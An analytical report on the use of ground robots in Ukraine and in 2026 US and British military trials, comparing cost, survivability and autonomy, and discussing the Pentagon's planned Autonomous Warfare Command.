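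Robots save lives most clearly when they evacuate the wounded. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* describes wounded soldiers who wait a week on average, and sometimes a month, because rescue is dangerous. In one case, a drone killed the driver of an armoured vehicle sent to fetch a casualty, and six other soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the same person.

In March 2026, commanders near Pokrovsk sent a Bizon robot to evacuate a wounded soldier because they judged the route too exposed and too heavily mined for a conventional vehicle. The robot drove about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours. A drone hit it and its operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

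Robots also do engineering work, and some drive explosives into Russian positions and blow up there, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*.

### Armed robots

In the summer of 2025, a Droid TW 12.7, a robot with a heavy machine gun, defended an intersection for 45 days against repeated Russian assaults. The robot spared the infantry who would otherwise have held the position, but it still depended on people. A remote operator controlled the gun, and crews flying aerial drones watched the area continuously and sent the operator what they saw.

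By April 2026 robots had also captured a Russian position. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) discusses the event and warns readers not to expect real-life Terminators. In July a Ukrainian uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot engaged targets. The robot's machine gun had an AI-assisted targeting system, which could mean software that finds targets or only software that keeps the gun pointed at a target the operator has chosen.

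According to analyst Jack Watling, as reported by Defense One (2025), armies want robots to pin down an enemy with long bursts of fire because troops who do this from outside prepared positions are easy to locate and hit. Ukrainian forces have concluded that it is better to expose an uncrewed vehicle, he says.

This evidence does not strongly support the central idea of the Fort Knox test, that ground vehicles should search for targets. In the 45-day defence, aerial drones found the enemy and the ground robot carried a gun. *The Next Big Thing in the Ukraine War* (Jacoby, 2026) reports that Ukraine's goal for 2026 was 50,000 ground robots and 7 million aerial drones, or 140 aerial drones for each ground robot. An army with that many aerial drones has less need for a ground vehicle that drives up a hill to see what is on the other side.

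A ground robot that scouts could still be useful under dense trees, in weather too bad for small drones to fly, or where someone has to watch a road for days. All three conditions are common in Europe. But the best evidence from Ukraine is for robots that carry things, and DARPA is only considering supply and evacuation as later jobs for its vehicles.

### How many there are and who drives them

Ukraine's forces received about 2,000 ground robots in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute. In April 2026 the government planned to contract for 25,000 more in the first half of the year, as eWeek's *Ukraine Plans 25,000 Ground Robots as Battlefield Automation Accelerates* (2026) reported. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said this was twice as many as in all of 2025. Since 25,000 is less than twice the 15,000 robots received that year, he may have been comparing it with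 the number contracted in 2025.

These figures do not measure how many robots are at the front on a given day, which depends on how many have been destroyed or are waiting for repair. The number of units using robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026.

Fedorov has also reported more than 7,000 missions in one month. The ministry's later total averages about 13,000 a month, so use has probably grown quickly. Ukrainian officials have reason to advertise such growth, and a short supply run may count as one mission, the same as a 12-hour rescue.

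Russia also uses ground robots for supply, evacuation and combat. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military, told Asia Times that Russia probably has fewer of them at the front than Ukraine, and that communications problems have held back wider use.

Software probably does only a small share of the driving for ground robots in Ukraine, though there is no good public figure. A remotely driven robot becomes a stationary target if it loses its radio link, but software like RACER's would let it keep moving.

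Driving software would save relatively few drivers. One Ukrainian unit used a single TerMIT for 18 sorties in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move, or about five hours per sortie. If that were typical, 13,000 missions a month would take about 65,000 hours of driving, which fewer than 300 people could do working eight hours a day. Actual crews also include people who load and repair the robots, and the software would not replace them. The stronger argument for autonomy is that it would let robots keep operating after losing their control link and work where Russian jamming now keeps them out.

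### Losses and price

Bidochko writes that mines, drones, gunfire, lost links and bad terrain often destroy ground robots. In an extreme case, a Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission.

That is a loss rate of six in seven on one very dangerous route. The TerMIT that made 18 sorties in a month suggests a far lower rate on another route. Soldiers tell such stories because they are unusual, so neither example is typical. There seems to be no reliable public loss rate for all of Ukraine's robots.

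The losses are bearable because the robots are cheap. Small Wars Journal puts the price of one vehicle at $10,000 to $30,000, so the six lost robots cost between $60,000 and $180,000. Bidochko considers their loss justified because the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly through the same ground.

Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, contrasts the "attritable" robots that Ukraine is buying, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, with many American robots that are more complicated. The sensors and computers alone on the American RACER buggy, for example, probably cost more than a whole Ukrainian robot.

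The complicated vehicle is worth its higher price only if it survives more often or does something the cheap one can't. Speed might justify the price, because a faster vehicle spends less time where drones can find it. The Bizon averaged about 2 kilometres per hour on its rescue, including any stops, while RACER's vehicles averaged 16 in the third field experiment.

If drones or mines destroy a robot at random, on average once every ten hours of driving, its chance of surviving a trip of *t* hours is e^(−*t*/10). The table applies this invented rate to a 24-kilometre round trip, using prices of $20,000 for the cheap robot and $650,000 for the complicated one. The higher figure is the Army's price ceiling for its new armed robot, not the price of a RACER vehicle.

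| | Cheap, slow robot | Complicated, fast robot |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20,000 | $650,000 |
| Speed | 2 km/h | 16 km/h |
| Time on the route | 12 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Chance of surviving the trip | 30% | 86% |
| Average cost of losses per trip | $14,000 | $91,000 |

The cheap robot is much the better choice for carrying ammunition unless the fast one carries much more, which it may not. Overland AI's ULTRA carries up to 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms), only slightly more than a TerMIT. For a wounded soldier on board, the difference between 30% and 86% matters far more than the price.

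A scout falls somewhere between these cases. No one dies when a scout is lost, but if it drives into a minefield before it has seen anything, the commander learns only that the minefield is there. The Army could also put simpler driving software on cheap robots, using cameras instead of lasers, as the University of Washington team tried to do. The robots would be less safe at high speed, but that matters less for a vehicle the Army expects to lose.

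### Repair, training and too many models

About 200 Ukrainian companies make ground robots, and the defence ministry has approved some 40 new models since the start of 2025. Competition among the companies lets units try new designs quickly, but a battalion with five models may need five sets of spare parts and five kinds of training. *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (Griessel, 2026) reports that the lack of common standards makes the robots hard to operate at scale.

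RACER uses one set of driving software for very different vehicles. This approach could ease part of this problem by letting a soldier learn one interface for several robots, but it would not make their tracks or batteries interchangeable.

The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* concludes that donors help most when they supply robots together with batteries, generators, chargers, spare parts, support vehicles and instructors, and least when they donate systems untested in battlefield conditions, because those are likely to fail. No published account of the Fort Knox test gives the number of mechanics the four vehicles needed or how long they could run before needing fuel or repairs.

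Troops may also value robots for reasons that a test of driving and detection wouldn't reveal. Officers of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps told reporters that the machines reduced paperwork. With a shared live picture, the officer running the battle could coordinate units without waiting for requests to go up and down the chain of command.

### Other trials in 2026

Several other trials in 2026 covered parts of the mission that the Fort Knox test left out. The table lists them by date. The dates given for Project Convergence, the Bradley trial and the Kenya exercise are those of the press reports.

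| Date | Trial | Vehicles | Task | Autonomy | Live or simulated fire | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Project Convergence-Capstone 6, US Army | Gereon robots | Taking part in a large Army experiment | Described as an autonomous fleet | Unclear | The maker reported success |
| 26 August | Bradley trial, US Army | Bradley armoured vehicle with small robots aboard | Carrying robots that could scout or attack | Described as a swarm | Unclear | The Bradley carried the load |
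| Planned for mid-October | GroundBreaker 1, North Dakota | Industry's robots | At least one job, such as scouting, supply, bomb disposal or evacuation | Obstacle avoidance wanted | None in the plan | Good performers may compete for a prototype contract |
| 15 October | Fort Knox, DARPA | Four RACER vehicles | Searching for targets | Driving and detection | Simulated | One successful search and strike |
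| 12 November | Grafenwoehr, Germany, US Army | Two R3NEGADE vehicles and several drones | Launching a drone strike; carrying a missile | The drones struck "autonomously" | Live | The drones hit a target |
| 3 December | Haraka Storm, Kenya, British Army | Two Gereon robots | Scouting for targets | Unclear | Unclear | Targeting cycle ten times faster |

The demonstration in Germany complements the Fort Knox test because it used real weapons. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026) reports that one drone dropped smoke on the target, and then a launcher on a R3NEGADE sent up the drones that struck it. A second R3NEGADE carried a Javelin missile on a remotely operated mount. Soldiers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade made a separate attack with a drone they flew themselves, using the view from its camera.

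It is unclear from the word "autonomously" whether an operator or the drones chose the target, and therefore how US policy would classify the weapon. In the account, the vehicle also launches the drones but does not search for anything, so the Army demonstrated the strike, while DARPA has mostly demonstrated the search. Neither has publicly shown a ground vehicle that finds a target across miles of unfamiliar country and then takes part in a live strike on it.

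Troy Brannon, who led the event, said the Army needs "scalable, cheap, affordable, lethal options". The Army is testing whether it can get them by combining commercial technology with weapons it already has. This approach is closer to Ukraine's than RACER's was.

Writing about the Bradley trial in *Bradley Fighting Vehicle Lugging Load Of Swarming Ground Drones*, Trevithick (2026) argues that armoured vehicles which release swarms of small robots would give the Army many new ways to scout and attack. Carrying the robots most of the way in a crewed vehicle also avoids much of the long drive that makes ground robots slow and vulnerable. But the Bradley's crew then has to come within the robots' range of the enemy.

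GroundBreaker 1, at Camp Grafton, was designed to be more useful to a buyer than a scripted demonstration. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members were to operate the vehicles in realistic field conditions and comment on how usable and effective they were. The Pentagon asked for complete systems that could work with its existing networks, with capabilities including autonomous obstacle avoidance. That is a much lower standard than RACER's goal of driving off road as fast as a person. Entrants could choose between jobs as different as bomb disposal and carrying supplies, so the event could not rank them all against each other.

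### The claim of a tenfold faster targeting cycle

The British exercise in Kenya is the closest counterpart to the Fort Knox test. Two Gereons, small tracked robots from ARX Robotics, served as forward scouts. *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026) reports that they were linked directly to the British Army's digital targeting network for the first time, together with the command system ASGARD and HX-2 attack drones. American soldiers had already seen the Gereon at Project Convergence, and *ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the demonstration there was successful.

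It is unclear how the tenfold gain was measured. A targeting cycle runs from finding a target to striking it, but the timing could start when a robot's camera first detects a vehicle or when the report reaches headquarters, and stop when an officer approves the attack or when the drone arrives. The slower cycle used for comparison could come from another team in the same exercise, an earlier exercise, or an estimate of how long the cycle takes by voice radio.

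These choices can greatly change the result. Suppose that, by the old method, soldiers need 5 minutes to identify a target, 40 to pass the report through several headquarters and 5 to decide, and the weapon then takes 10 minutes to arrive, for a total of an hour. If a digital network cuts the 40 minutes to 4, reporting is ten times faster, but the whole cycle takes 24 minutes, so it is only two and a half times faster. Cutting the whole cycle to 6 minutes would require a faster or closer weapon, because the flight alone takes 10.

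The gain may also have little to do with the robots, since human scouts with a tablet on the same network might report just as quickly. To isolate what the robots added, the Army would have to time both kinds of scout on the same network, against the same targets, several times each. It would also need to count attacks on the wrong objects, since an operator can speed up any targeting cycle by checking less.

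A large improvement in reporting is plausible, as a digital link is often much faster than voice messages. But the figure is not good evidence that robot scouts find targets ten times faster than people do.

### From an experiment to a fielded vehicle

DARPA does not equip units. Before the Fort Knox system could reach troops, a funded programme would have to choose a production vehicle, target detector and launcher, test them together, and pay for years of spare parts and training. An army would probably not buy RACER's research buggies as they are.

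A company with a finished robot has a shorter route to an order. TechRadar's *Addressing one of the most dangerous missions in ground combat* reports that ABRIS DG, which makes an evacuation robot called UNEX, did well enough in a competition to gain access to a ten-year Army contracting channel. GroundBreaker 1 offers a similar route through a consortium of drone companies and an online marketplace, but neither route guarantees an order.

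The Pentagon has also changed who manages such purchases. In mid-2026 a memo from Defense Secretary Hegseth created a direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (DRPM-UxS), who is responsible for a whole group of programmes (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A single manager could make it easier for DARPA to find a buyer, or could favour aerial drones, which the Pentagon has found easier to adopt than ground vehicles.

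### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, two weeks before the Fort Knox test. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. A combatant command directs forces from several services, as US European Command does. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the new command would also have "service-like authorities". These are powers that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services, such as buying equipment.

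The aim is to deliver a better version sooner after a unit discovers that something doesn't work. Hegseth drew this lesson from Ukraine, where he thinks the ability to adapt has mattered more than any one type of drone. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would also set up its own component of the command.

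A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets these dates:

- by 4 December 2026, guidance to the forces and instructions to the services on careers in robotics;
- by 31 December, talks with Congress about the new powers;
- by 7 January 2027, the Pentagon's choice of commander goes to President Trump;
- by 1 October 2027, the command begins operating.

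The most immediate obstacle to the new autonomous command is money. In *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, Myers (2026) reports that the start-up funds are supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and that its passage is in doubt. Myers also points to force structure, the units and people the command would have. The services would have to supply many of them, but they have their own uses for trained drone operators.

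The command also needs a law. If Congress does not pass one, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. That might allow a headquarters to open on time, but it would not provide money that Congress had not approved.

Project Agincourt is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. Vincent points out that France went on to win the Hundred Years' War. A cheap new weapon can win a battle before the other side adapts, and in Ukraine both sides adapt continually.

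It is uncertain how much the command would do for ground robots. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things worth more than the drones it loses. A scout with RACER's sensors fits that mission less well than a $20,000 robot or an aerial drone. But a headquarters that can both buy and test equipment could give troops DARPA's software without waiting for one of the services to start a programme.

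As of early December 2026, no programme had publicly adopted the Fort Knox system. DARPA still planned to let soldiers try it that month, and an army would normally want their comments before committing money. The parts may well be adopted separately. Overland AI and Field AI can already sell their driving software, but the combination of satellite cueing, target detection and an armed team has no announced buyer.
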